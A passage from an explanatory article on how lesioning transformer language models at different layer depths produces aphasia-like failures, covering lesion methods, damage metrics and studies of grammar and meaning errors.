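# How the depth of damage in a transformer language model shapes its failures

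## Layers, lesions and ways of measuring the damage

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time, using a stack of layers that share a design but have different learned weights. A small model may have a dozen layers and a large one eighty or more. To find out what the layers at different depths contribute, researchers often borrow a method from neurology. They damage, or lesion, one part of a trained model and record how its language breaks down. Damage near the input usually does more harm than damage near the output. In a large study, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) found that several errors of syntax and meaning peaked after lesions in the early layers, while lesions beyond about 70% of the depth had almost no effect on the symptoms they scored. Other experiments partly disagree, and the results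 depend heavily on what the researchers damaged and what they measured.

### From tokens to probabilities

Most of the models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT and Llama. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their computation as a running sum. The text is first split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps 2,048 numbers, which is the starting value of that token's residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the stream and adds it to the stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score (a logit) for every entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A decoding rule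 then picks a token, the program appends it to the text, and the computation starts again.

In symbols, a layer does this:

x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(norm(x_l))

Here x_l is the stream that enters layer l, norm rescales it to a standard size, and F_l is the layer's computation. The normalisation applies only to the input of F_l, not to the running sum, an arrangement known as pre-norm. The formula combines two steps that *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) writes separately. Attention comes first, h = x_l + Attn(norm(x_l)), and the feed-forward part then works on the result, x_{l+1} = h + FFN(norm(h)).

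Attention moves information between positions in the text using four matrices. The query matrix turns the current token's vector into a query, and the key matrix turns the vector at each available position into a key. How well the query matches each key determines how much weight that position gets. The value matrix extracts the content each position will supply, and the output matrix converts the weighted mixture of that content into a form the layer can add to the stream.

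The feed-forward part handles each position separately, with three matrices. *Prox* (2026) gives the formula for SwiGLU, the most common current version:

FFN(x) = (xW_up ⊙ SiLU(xW_gate))W_down

The up matrix expands the vector into a longer list of intermediate values. The gate matrix produces a second list of the same length, which passes through SiLU (a smooth function that outputs zero when its input is zero) and then multiplies the first list entry by entry. The down matrix compresses the product back to the width of the stream.

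A layer can be removed because its output, F_l, is added to its input. Without F_l, the formula becomes x_{l+1} = x_l, so the next layer still receives a vector of the right size and the computation runs to the end. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) tested this on image classifiers in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. In a 15-layer network without residual connections, deleting any single layer reduced performance to chance. In a 110-layer residual network, few single deletions made a noticeable difference. They attribute this to the number of routes a signal can take. It can pass through or bypass each block, so n blocks offer 2^n routes from input to output. Deleting one block closes half of them and leaves 2^{n−1} open, whereas a network without residual connections has only one route. The residual connection guarantees only that the network will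 produce an output, and experiments are needed to find out how good that output is.

### Kinds of lesion

The finest-grained lesions target a single matrix. Roll and colleagues set each of its weights to zero at random with probability s, the severity. At s = 0.75, a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix keeps about 1.05 million of its 4.19 million weights. They do not scale up the remaining weights to compensate, so the matrix's output, averaged over random draws, is a quarter of the original. Each draw also adds random distortion. In a query or key matrix, the lesion also shrinks the matching scores, which tends to spread attention more evenly over the text.

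At s = 1, some of these lesions have the same effect, at least in layers without additive bias terms, which many recent models omit. Zeroing the gate or up matrix makes the entry-by-entry product zero, and zeroing the down matrix makes the output zero, so all three lesions remove the feed-forward part. Zeroing the value or output matrix likewise removes the attention part. Zeroing the query or key matrix instead makes all the matching scores equal, so attention takes a plain average over the positions it can attend to.

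Noise is the main alternative to zeroing. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) add it layer by layer to the 40-layer language model inside LLaVA 1.6, a system that can name pictures. They change each affected weight w to w(1 + N(0, σ)), where N(0, σ) is a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero. They prefer noise because it is graded and, they argue, preserves the statistical structure of the activations. That argument seems to suit small values of σ better than the values they test, which run from 1.1 to 2.0. If σ is a standard deviation, even 1.1 reverses the sign of about 18% of the affected weights.

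Coarser lesions remove or reorder whole layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers one at a time and, separately, swapped adjacent layers, running layer l+1 before layer l. A swap destroys no weights, so it tests whether the order of the computation matters. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) also ran the middle layers in reverse order, in random order and in parallel. They compare the layers to painters on an assembly line who pass along one canvas, each adding a few strokes or none. If a painter is missing, or two work in the wrong order, the picture is not necessarily ruined.

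Lesions differ greatly in how much of a model they damage. Deleting a layer disables all seven of its matrices at once, and one layer is a larger share of a sixteen-layer model than of an eighty-layer one. So a flat curve from one kind of lesion and a steep curve from another may not contradict each other.

### Measuring the damage

KL divergence compares the next-token probabilities of the two models directly. If p(v) is the intact model's probability for vocabulary entry v, and q(v) the damaged model's, then

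KL = Σ_v p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

and experimenters average this over many positions. They usually feed both models the same fixed text, a procedure called teacher forcing, so that one disagreement cannot contaminate the next. KL is zero when the two distributions are identical. It registers shifts in probability whether or not they would alter a word of the output.

Whether a lesion changes the next word depends on the decoding rule. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. If a lesion changes the probabilities of three candidates from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the KL divergence is 0.085 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the text stays the same. If it changes them from 0.41, 0.40 and 0.19 to 0.40, 0.41 and 0.19, the divergence is about 0.00025 nats, more than 300 times smaller, but the text changes. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) proves that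 if no score moves by more than ε, the greedy choice stays the same whenever the top score leads the runner-up by more than 2ε. The proof is for small numerical disturbances, but the condition holds for lesions too. After the first differing token, the two models are continuing different texts, so further differences need not reflect further damage.

Top-choice agreement is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. It does not reflect probability changes below the top rank, and it counts a switch from "big" to "large" the same as a switch from "big" to "the". Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied how it relates to KL in 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models, some with layers removed and some with noisy weights. For a given model and body of text, the rate of changed top choices grew roughly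 as the square root of KL, so a hundredfold fall in KL means only about a tenfold fall in changed choices. But the conversion factor varied fourfold across models and texts. When two copies measured on different models and texts had change rates at least 10% apart, the copy with more changed choices had the lower KL in 11% of cases. Comparing depths within one model on one text is therefore safer than comparing KL values from different papers.

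Identical output is also a fragile standard, because even an undamaged model's output can change with the run-time configuration. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an undamaged 7-billion-parameter model solved mathematics problems under greedy decoding in several configurations. Its outputs diverged on over 90% of the problems with 16-bit BF16 arithmetic and on 2.2% with 32-bit arithmetic. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes how greedy decoding can also produce repetition without any lesion, so a loop in a damaged model's text may be partly due to the decoding rule.

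Perplexity compares a model's predictions with a real text instead of with the intact model's predictions. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the text's tokens, so a perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model that gets more tokens wrong can still have the better score if its confidence is better calibrated. Because perplexity is an average, it can also stay the same when a change lowers the probability of some tokens and raises that of others, as *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) notes. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported a layer-deletion test on a transformer in which only the first layer looked crucial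 and every other deletion raised perplexity almost imperceptibly. These limitations of perplexity may partly explain that result.

Benchmark accuracy, the share of test questions answered correctly, can hide changes in the same way. Dutta and colleagues dropped more and more of the last layers from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, barely moved at first, while the number of answers that switched between right and wrong rose almost linearly. The switches cancel because models tend to be less certain of their wrong answers, so those answers change more easily, sometimes to the right option. Multiple-choice accuracy can also hide changes because each answer is only one token long. In a separate test of open-ended dialogue, models compressed by rounding their weights did worse when they had many switched answers, even where their benchmark accuracy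 had held up.

The usual tool for testing grammar is the minimal pair, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here". The model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50% on average. The sentences need to be paired because a sentence's probability depends on its meaning as well as its grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, confirmed on 280,000 English and Chinese pairs that probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly once they are no longer paired. A lesioned model can pass without being able to write, because the score stays the same if the damage makes both sentences very improbable but does not change which is more probable.

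Scoring free text comes closest to measuring what a reader would notice. The experimenter lets the damaged model write and then labels the errors, for example with *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (2025), which adapts a clinical test for language loss and includes an automated scorer that its developers checked against human experts. Only this kind of measure gives a full failure profile, with separate counts for repetition, nonsense words and missing function words. However, the scorer's mistakes and the decoding rule affect the results, and the method misses damage that never changes a chosen token.

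The logit lens involves no lesion, but its results often appear beside lesion results. It applies the unembedding matrix directly to the residual stream after an intermediate layer to get a provisional prediction. Lad and colleagues use it to track how far each layer's provisional prediction is from the final one. This measures what the unembedding matrix can decode at each layer, so a poor provisional prediction may mean that the information is absent or that it is present in a form the matrix does not fit. A good provisional prediction does not prove that the model could do without the later layers.

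### Three claims about depth

Discussions of these experiments tend to conflate the claims that early lesions do more damage, that they do a different kind of damage, and that late layers do nothing.

KL or a total count of errors can measure how much damage a lesion does to a given model, but a difference in the kind of damage would have to appear in the failure profile. A model might make the same mixture of errors wherever the lesion falls, only more of them when it falls early. Since severe damage may look different from mild damage of the same origin, a fair test has to compare lesions of similar strength. Roll and colleagues ran such a comparison in two models, matching feed-forward lesions to attention lesions with nearly equal KL, and the symptom profiles still differed clearly. Their comparison was between parts of a layer, so establishing a difference in kind between depths would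 require matching early lesions to late ones.

"Late layers do nothing" is by far the strongest of the three claims, and it usually rests on a null result. A late lesion may shift probabilities without changing any greedy choice, or it may damage an ability that the test didn't measure. Other components may also compensate for the lesion (self-repair). If residual networks survive single deletions because other routes stay open, a model might tolerate losing any one of several late layers but fail when it loses them all.

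### States the model never met in training

Training fits each layer to the streams that intact earlier layers produce. Any lesion may create a stream unlike these, and the later layers' response may then reveal little about what the missing part did.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of the information a component carried, from spoofing, the harm done by whatever replaces the component's output. A zero can cause spoofing because later layers still receive it as input, and it can mislead them. To reduce spoofing, they replaced a component's output with the constant that does the least harm. On a task in which GPT-2 small has to supply the right name at the end of a sentence, the remaining damage for the median component was 11.1% of the damage from zeroing and 33.0% of the damage from substituting the component's average output.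 So for a typical component in that task, most of the apparent importance under zeroing came from spoofing by the zero. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) adds that zeroing a component irrelevant to a task can still disturb later components that the task needs.

Unnatural activations do not always mislead researchers. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common ways of editing activations all push them outside their natural range. They call this shift harmless when it lies in directions that do not affect later computation, and pernicious when it activates pathways that are normally dormant. Telling these cases apart is hard because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) observes, there is no ground truth for which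 interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

An abnormal state that arises in layer 2 can disrupt nearly every layer of the model, while one that arises just before the end can disrupt very few. Lad and colleagues partly explain the severe effect of deleting the first layer this way. Some of the extra damage from early lesions may therefore come from spoofing, and zeroing each layer in turn does not show how much.

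Roll and colleagues accept the difficulty and treat a failure profile as a stress test, not as a description of a component's normal function. In one model, they also tested replacing weights with their mean instead of zero, and the results changed little. This offers limited reassurance because the two lesions were nearly identical. The mean of a weight matrix is so close to zero that the replacement values had about 0.2% of the magnitude of the weights they replaced. Row and column averages, which lie further from zero, reproduced the contrast between attention and feed-forward damage much less closely.

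## Scoring lesioned models for aphasia symptoms

Aphasia is a language impairment caused by brain damage, such as damage from a stroke. Clinicians describe it by the errors a patient makes. One patient may leave out small grammatical words, while another speaks fluently but makes little sense. Roll and colleagues describe lesioned language models the same way, checking each model's writing for 21 symptoms. Their results are the main evidence that the depth of a lesion affects the kind of errors a model makes as well as the number.

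### The models and the lesions

The five models have about one billion parameters each and come from three families, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. Llama and OLMo each provide a base model, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to answer requests. The one Gemma model is instruction-tuned. It has 26 layers and the other four models have 16 each, for a total of 90.

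Each layer has seven matrices, four in attention and three in the feed-forward part. Roll's team lesioned each matrix separately at severities of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, for about 2,500 lesions in total. They drew one random pattern of zeros for each partial lesion, and they restored the original weights before each new lesion.

Each damaged model then responded to 20 prompts under greedy decoding, with a limit of 80 tokens. The total of 112,426 scored outputs includes many repeats of the same lesion with the same prompt, for which greedy decoding would normally produce the same text. The 44,527 outputs left after removing repeats are the better measure of how much evidence there is.

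### The Text Aphasia Battery

*The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* is a text-only version of the Quick Aphasia Battery, a short clinical test. It has four subtests, and the lesion study used five prompts from each. In the connected text subtest, the model responds to open requests such as "Tell me about your first job". In word comprehension, it chooses from six words to answer questions such as which object is used for cutting. In sentence comprehension, it answers yes/no questions such as "Are witnesses questioned by police?", and in repetition, it must copy a word or sentence exactly. The TAB omits picture naming, the task in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), because text-only models cannot process images.

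The 21 symptoms fall into five categories. Each is simply present or absent in a given output.

| Category | Symptoms |
|---|---|
| Semantic | Word-finding difficulty (anomia), empty speech, jargon, invented words (neologisms), wrong content words (semantic paraphasias), unclear meaning, unclear target |
| Syntactic | Missing word endings (bound morphemes), missing function words, short and simplified utterances, misused grammar (paragrammatism) |
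| Phonological | Sound errors such as "coffah" for "coffee" (phonemic paraphasias), repeated attempts at a word (*conduite d'approche*) |
| Fluency | False starts, repeating or revising a phrase (retracing), halting and effortful speech, pauses within utterances, pauses between utterances |
| Other | Inappropriate repetition (perseverations), stock phrases (stereotypies and automatisms), off-topic content |

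Some of these labels suit speech better than text. The battery's developers had dropped the labels for unclear target, halting speech and both kinds of pause as not applicable to text. The lesion study restored them, but its depth map leaves out the pauses. The original protocol uses symptom labels only for connected text and marks the other subtests right or wrong. The lesion study labels symptoms in all four subtests, although most symptoms are unlikely to appear in a one-word answer.

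Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from Google, labels the symptoms in each text. Its instructions include a definition and an example of each symptom, and two labelled transcripts. To validate it, five speech-language pathologists labelled 561 texts, 306 from people with aphasia and 255 from lesioned models. The developers measured agreement on the 82 texts that at least two pathologists had labelled, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With common symptoms weighted more heavily, kappa was 0.286 between pathologists and 0.255 between Gemini and the pathologists' majority view.

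Gemini agreed with the experts almost as well as the experts agreed with each other, but neither agreement was very strong. The developers attribute this to the difficulty of spotting subtle features in text without tone of voice or gesture. The validation also didn't test the damage levels used in the depth map. Its lesioned models had 10% to 40% damage, while the map uses only lesions of 75% and 100%.

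### What the damaged models wrote

The examples below come from Gemma, with the named matrix set entirely to zero. The prompt is a request to describe a scene in which a boy is pushing a girl.

| Lesion | Relative depth | Excerpt | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | "The girl is looking down at him." | None |
| Gate matrix, layer 0 | 0% | "the. the. the. the." | Stock phrases; short and simplified |
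| Up matrix, layer 8 | 32% | "The girl is the girl. She has a thing." | Unclear meaning |
| Key matrix, layer 12 | 48% | "The boy is pushing the girl." (repeated) | Repetition |

The gate and up lesions both remove the whole feed-forward part, so they are the same operation at different depths. In the first layer, this operation destroyed the sentence, while a third of the way through the model it left the grammar intact but removed the meaning. One pair of outputs is weak evidence, but the study was designed to measure this sort of difference.

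One bad output can also count towards several symptoms. After a lesion to the value matrix in layer 0, a model wrote "I have a mess.no that you. I have.Please." Gemini labelled the text as jargon, with invented words, unclear meaning and off-topic content.

The study's main statistical result concerns which matrix is damaged rather than its depth. Roll and colleagues compared feed-forward with attention lesions in the same model and layer and at the same severity. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of symptom rates was 3.73 percentage points, about the same as the change produced by one step up in severity. It rose to 8.05 points for complete lesions. After correction for testing 21 symptoms, only two individual differences were statistically reliable. Feed-forward lesions produced more unclear meaning (by 2.72 points) and more false starts (by 0.98). The depth map combines lesions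 to all the matrices, so it does not show whether an early peak comes from attention damage, feed-forward damage or both.

*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) had reported a match between damaged models and clinical types of aphasia, so the lesion study scored 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of transcribed speech, in the same way as its models' outputs. The two sets of texts had some similarities, but their overall mixtures of symptoms were very different. Syntactic symptoms averaged 18.5% in the human texts and 1.1% in the models' outputs, while repetition loops appeared in 10.9% of the human texts and 43.4% of the outputs. The closest match was between key-matrix lesions and anomic aphasia, in which people struggle to find words, with a similarity of 0.81 on a scale where 1 is an identical pattern. But key-matrix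 lesions also scored 0.70 against people without aphasia. The symptom names are best read as descriptions of the text that imply nothing about the mechanism behind it.

### Symptoms by depth

The team plotted the rate of each symptom against the relative depth of the damaged layer, using the lesions of 75% and 100% severity.

Four semantic symptoms were concentrated in the first half of the model: unclear meaning, unclear target, invented words and wrong content words. Three of the four syntactic symptoms peaked at 0% depth: missing word endings, missing function words, and short and simplified utterances. The phonological symptoms peaked near 60% depth, as did false starts, retracing and halting speech. Lesions beyond about 70% depth had almost no effect on any symptom.

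Roll and colleagues found this order surprising. Meaning seems a higher-level property of language than the form of words, so one might expect damage to later layers to disrupt meaning. The 70% result also contrasts with studies in which middle and late layers best match human brain activity. Roll and colleagues suggest that models may do their most essential work as early as possible.

One published output illustrates the later peak. After a 75% lesion to the gate matrix in layer 15, a model gave "kneec" as the name of the object used for cutting, then kept repeating the word. If the model was Gemma, as in the examples above, layer 15 is 60% of the way through the network.

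The formal test was whether symptoms in the same category respond to depth in similar ways. It used the correlation between curves of each symptom's rate against depth, which is 1 if two curves rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.521 for pairs within a category and 0.226 for pairs from different categories. If the relationship is a straight line, one curve accounts for about 27% of the variation in the other at a correlation of 0.521, and about 5% at 0.226.

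The team shuffled the category labels 5,000 times to test whether chance could explain the gap. A gap this large almost never appeared in the shuffled data (p = 0.0004). The curves have different shapes, and the categories capture part of the difference, so depth does more than scale every symptom up or down together.

Symptoms in some categories correlate much more strongly with each other than in others. The average correlation within a category was 0.971 for the "other" symptoms, 0.578 for semantic, 0.541 for syntactic and 0.295 for fluency. The fluency figure is only a little above the average for unrelated categories. There is no published figure for the two phonological symptoms, but the overall average of 0.521 implies about 0.1 if the categories have the sizes in the table of symptoms above. (The paper's own counts of pairs imply slightly different sizes, but those do not reproduce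 the average.) The phonological and fluency symptoms may all peak near 60%, but their curves otherwise have little in common.

Overlapping labels probably account for some of the similarity within categories. A model stuck in a loop repeats itself, relies on a stock phrase and strays from the topic, which would explain why those three curves are almost identical. Similarly, the battery's example of a missing word ending, "I go to store", is also missing an article. The correlations also don't measure where a category peaks, since two curves could match perfectly and both peak at 90%.

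### How common the symptoms are

The depth map shows where each symptom is most frequent, but not how frequent it is. For every symptom, the team rescaled the rates with the formula

(rate − lowest rate) / (highest rate − lowest rate)

so the lowest point is always 0 and the highest always 1. A symptom that ranges from 0% to 0.3% of outputs looks just as dramatic as one that ranges from 5% to 60%.

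Several of the symptoms are rare. Across all lesions, the average syntactic symptom appeared in 1.1% of outputs and the average phonological symptom in 0.2%. About half of the 44,527 distinct outputs come from the severe lesions on the map, or roughly 2,200 for each of the ten bands of depth. At the average rates, each band would contain about 24 outputs with a given syntactic symptom and four or five with a given phonological one. Severe lesions may well produce higher rates, but a phonological peak could still consist of a handful of texts.

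The comparison with undamaged models is also sobering. These are the average rates per symptom for the connected-text prompts, which give a model the most room to make errors:

| Category | Intact models | Lesioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| Syntactic | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Fluency | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Phonological | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Other | 32.3% | 33.4% |

On average, lesioned models had no more semantic symptoms than intact ones. The average covers every depth and severity, so many harmless lesions could hide a few very harmful ones. But if early lesions raised the semantic rate, something else must have lowered it. Repetition may have done so, since a model that keeps repeating one clear sentence makes no errors of meaning. The five models may also have unequal weight in the two columns.

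The figures for the intact models are not very reliable. They come from 7,980 records, but five models answering five prompts under greedy decoding should produce only about 25 different texts, so a few odd answers could noticeably shift the semantic rate. The fluency result looks less vulnerable to this problem, because fluency symptoms appeared in the lesioned models but almost never in the intact ones.

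Rescaling also makes the 70% finding harder to interpret. A value near 0 on the map means that a symptom is close to its lowest rate at any depth, which may still differ from the intact model's rate, and the map does not show that rate. Listing the unscaled rates at each depth next to the intact ones would make it easier to judge how little effect the late lesions have.

The map may also reflect some models more than others. Instruction-tuned models had 81% less symptom burden than base models, so unless the analysis weighted the models equally, the two base models would contribute most of the symptoms on the map. The battery's developers warn that base models may do badly on it regardless of their linguistic ability, because the tasks require them to follow instructions. The profiles of base and tuned versions were similar in shape, with an average correlation of 0.857, which eases the concern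 somewhat, but that comparison was across damaged components, not depths.

### How far to trust the labels

The team tested the scoring by having other language models label some of the same outputs. Labels from Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, matched Gemini's in 93.6% of cases across 300 outputs and ten symptoms. But two scorers will often agree on rare symptoms just by marking them "absent" each time, and kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.455.

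Agreement on single symptoms was often much lower. It was 0.658 for repetition, but only 0.201 for short and simplified utterances and 0.069 for unclear meaning. The last two are among the symptoms that the depth map places early. A model from the Qwen family did even worse, with an average kappa of 0.026 over 500 outputs, barely above chance.

The two Google models' scores also conflicted on how symptoms differ between kinds of lesion. On the same set of outputs, each model's scores differed by 9 to 10 percentage points between key-matrix and feed-forward lesions, but the patterns of differences across symptoms tended to run in opposite directions (a similarity of −0.38).

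Partial lesions also introduce random variation. In a check on two of Gemma's layers, drawing a new pattern of zeros for the same matrix changed the symptom profile by 0.135 on average. Switching from the key matrix to a feed-forward matrix changed it by 0.173, which is not much more. Since the main study used one draw per partial lesion, some of the difference between neighbouring layers must be due to chance. Averaging over seven matrices and five models reduces the problem, and complete lesions avoid it because they involve no random draw.

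The decoding rule strongly affects repetition, the most common symptom. When the team tried 25 decoding settings on Gemma, gate lesions caused loops mostly in settings with little randomness and no penalty for repeating words, and the loops disappeared with more randomness and a strong penalty. These tests compared attention damage with feed-forward damage, so it is still unclear how a different decoding rule would change the depth map.

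Symptom counts can also miss the most severe damage. In another experiment on Gemma, the team zeroed all the gate matrices in the first 13 layers. The responses collapsed to little more than punctuation, and about 90% of them had at least one symptom. When the team instead zeroed the same number of weights at random, the responses stayed close to their normal length, yet 97% had at least one symptom. Roll and colleagues acknowledge that the battery describes punctuation-only text poorly. If early lesions cause such collapse more often than late ones, the depth map understates the harm from early lesions.

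The team describes the depth maps as exploratory, meaning that they suggest hypotheses for later work. The statistical test supports the claim that related symptoms have similar depth curves, but no comparable test was done for the locations of the peaks or the 70% boundary. Unlike the claims about particular symptoms, the boundary claim applies to every row of the map, so it does not depend on whether Gemini can tell unclear meaning from jargon. The evidence for the early syntactic peak is much weaker, because it comes from three rare symptoms and the scorers agreed poorly on at least one of them.

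### Larger models

The team ran smaller experiments on two larger, instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 2.5 family. They tested the 3-billion-parameter model with 70 minimal-pair items on syntax and meaning instead of free text. They lesioned the key, gate and up matrices at 75% severity in layers 7, 18 and 28, which are at about 20%, 51% and 80% of the model's depth.

Damage to the gate matrix in layer 7 cut accuracy by 52.5 points on syntax and 30 points on meaning. This left the model with at most 47.5% on syntax, about the level of guessing. Averaged over the three layers, gate lesions cut accuracy by 17.5 and 10 points, exactly a third of the losses in layer 7, so the net loss from the other two layers was zero.

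This evidence is useful support for the claim that early damage does more harm, because it does not depend on Gemini's labels. It also fits the idea that early lesions are especially bad for syntax. But it comes from one matrix in one early layer, and it does not help locate a boundary at 70% depth, since the lesion halfway through the model was already harmless on average.

Lesions to the key and up matrices left accuracy close to normal, even in layer 7. Zeroing either the gate or the up matrix completely has the same effect, so the contrast between them may arise because partial lesions affect them differently. The SiLU function turns a strongly negative gate value into almost zero, which switches off the corresponding entry in the feed-forward part. A 75% lesion would shrink a gate value of −8 to about −2 on average, changing SiLU's output from −0.003 to −0.24. Entries that should be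 off would then start to affect the result. A partial lesion of the up matrix mostly weakens and distorts entries that are already on.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, no single-layer lesion produced detectable symptoms. Accuracy on a separate test of 20 minimal-pair items also did not fall after 75% lesions in a middle layer. Symptoms appeared only when the team damaged several layers at once. Gate lesions of 25% severity produced repetition loops in 41% of outputs, compared with 2% for key-matrix lesions.

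The number of layers is unlikely to explain why this model was so much more robust, since it has 28 and Gemma has 26. Its greater width and differences in training may matter. The experiment was also small, with 12 lesion conditions compared with about 2,500 in the main study.

Still, this model tolerated damage to any single tested layer but not to several at once, and the same could be true of layers beyond 70% of the depth of a small model. The multi-layer experiments varied the severity of the damage but not its depth, so they do not show whether damaging a group of late layers does less harm than damaging a group of early ones.

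## Grammar and word-meaning errors in other lesion studies

The symptom battery placed syntactic and semantic failures in the early layers, but its syntactic peak depends on rare symptoms, and its scorers often disagreed. Other researchers have lesioned different models and used tests that are easier to score. They also found that grammar suffered most when the early layers were damaged. The main rival study's results on meaning seem to conflict with the battery's, because its models mostly gave wrong but related words after damage to the middle of the network.

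### A small lesion that harms grammar

In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested how a very small lesion affects grammar. They use "neuron" to mean the unit that computes one entry in the gate list of a feed-forward part. They ran Wikipedia text through a model, recorded each neuron's values before the SiLU function, and rescaled them to a mean of zero and a variance of one. They then calculated each neuron's Wasserstein distance from a standard bell curve, which is the average distance its values would have to move to form that curve. The neurons with the largest distances are the Wasserstein neurons.

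These neurons tend to produce very different outputs from nearly identical inputs. One in the second layer of Pythia 1.4B, a smaller model, separates "for" from "the" although it receives similar vectors for both. For eight of the ten token pairs it separated most, its values for both tokens were negative. Researchers have often treated negative values as inactive because SiLU and similar functions make them small.

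The lesion sets the negative values of the top 1% of neurons in each layer to zero and leaves their positive values alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, this affects about 143 of the 14,336 neurons per layer. SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so the lesion changes each affected gate output by at most about 0.28 before the up value multiplies it.

Any lesion that makes a model worse in general may also make its grammar worse. To control for this, the team applied the same clamp to the neurons with the smallest Wasserstein distances, adding more of them until perplexity rose as much as it had under the main lesion. This took 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral 7B and 20% in Qwen3 8B. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points. BLiMP and TSE are collections of minimal pairs. BLiMP covers 67 kinds of contrast, while TSE concentrates on agreement, reflexive pronouns and negative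 polarity items. The last column averages eight multiple-choice tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning.

| Model | Neurons clamped | BLiMP | TSE | Eight other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1%, largest distances | −3.7 | −29.2 | −3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40%, smallest distances | +0.3 | +1.5 | −10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1%, largest distances | −5.4 | −30.0 | −1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 50%, smallest distances | −0.5 | +2.6 | −8.1 |
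| Qwen3 8B | 1%, largest distances | −1.9 | −6.2 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20%, smallest distances | −1.2 | −2.4 | −1.7 |

In Llama and Mistral, clamping the Wasserstein neurons lowers TSE accuracy to about 55%, not far above guessing, and does fairly little harm to other abilities. The control lesion leaves grammar intact but harms the other abilities. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and it is strong evidence because a difference in overall severity cannot produce it. If grammar were simply more fragile than reasoning, both lesions would have harmed grammar more.

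The losses on BLiMP are modest even in Llama and Mistral, so the lesion mainly affects the few dependencies that TSE tests. In Qwen, the Wasserstein lesion does slightly more harm than the control on both kinds of test, and the dissociation largely disappears.

### Grammar damage by depth

Kong and colleagues divided Llama's 32 layers into eight groups of four and clamped the top 1% of neurons in one group at a time. Damaging the early groups raised error on both grammar tests much more than damaging the late ones. On BLiMP, the largest increases were in subject–verb agreement and in ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can supply, as in "Anna read two books and Ben read three".

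Negative polarity items are words such as "ever" that usually need a negative context: "No student has ever complained" is acceptable, but "The student has ever complained" is not. In TSE, clamping only the first four layers, roughly the first 10% of the depth, raised error on these items by 20%.

In a second version of the test, the team clamped every group up to a given depth. Error grew steadily as they added groups, so the later groups contribute something to grammar, at least when earlier layers are already damaged.

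This result supports the early syntactic peak in the symptom battery, using a model about eight times larger, a far gentler lesion, and a score based on sentence probabilities rather than another model's rating of a text. In both this study and the minimal-pair test on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, early damage to the gate side of the feed-forward part did the most harm. Neither shows how the effect of attention damage on grammar varies with depth.

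However, the depth test lacks the control that makes the whole-model result convincing. The team matched perplexity only for lesions that covered all 32 layers. The depth test also measured only grammar, so it can't show whether clamping the first four layers harms grammar in particular or does more harm to everything.

The clamp itself may also be a stronger lesion in early layers. It sets negative values to zero, so when a neuron gives two tokens negative values, clamping erases the difference between them completely. If one value is positive and the other negative, some of the difference survives. In a further analysis of Llama, Kong and colleagues looked at the pairs of tokens that Wasserstein neurons separate most. Pairs with two negative values were more common in the early layers, and clamping did more harm in layers that had more of them. Clamping the same 1% of neurons can therefore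 be a larger lesion in one layer than in another. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the analysis as suggestive.

They partly address it by reversing the sign of the negative outputs while keeping their size. Doing this to the top 2% of neurons throughout Llama raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277, so the sign clearly matters. That experiment also covered the whole model at once, so the uncertainty about depth remains.

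### Naming pictures with a damaged model

The best evidence against an early peak for meaning comes from *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, published in July 2026. Yang and colleagues showed pictures from the Philadelphia Naming Test, a standard clinical test, to LLaVA 1.6 and asked for a one-word answer. The intact model named 158 of the 175 pictures correctly, and the lesion experiments used only those 158.

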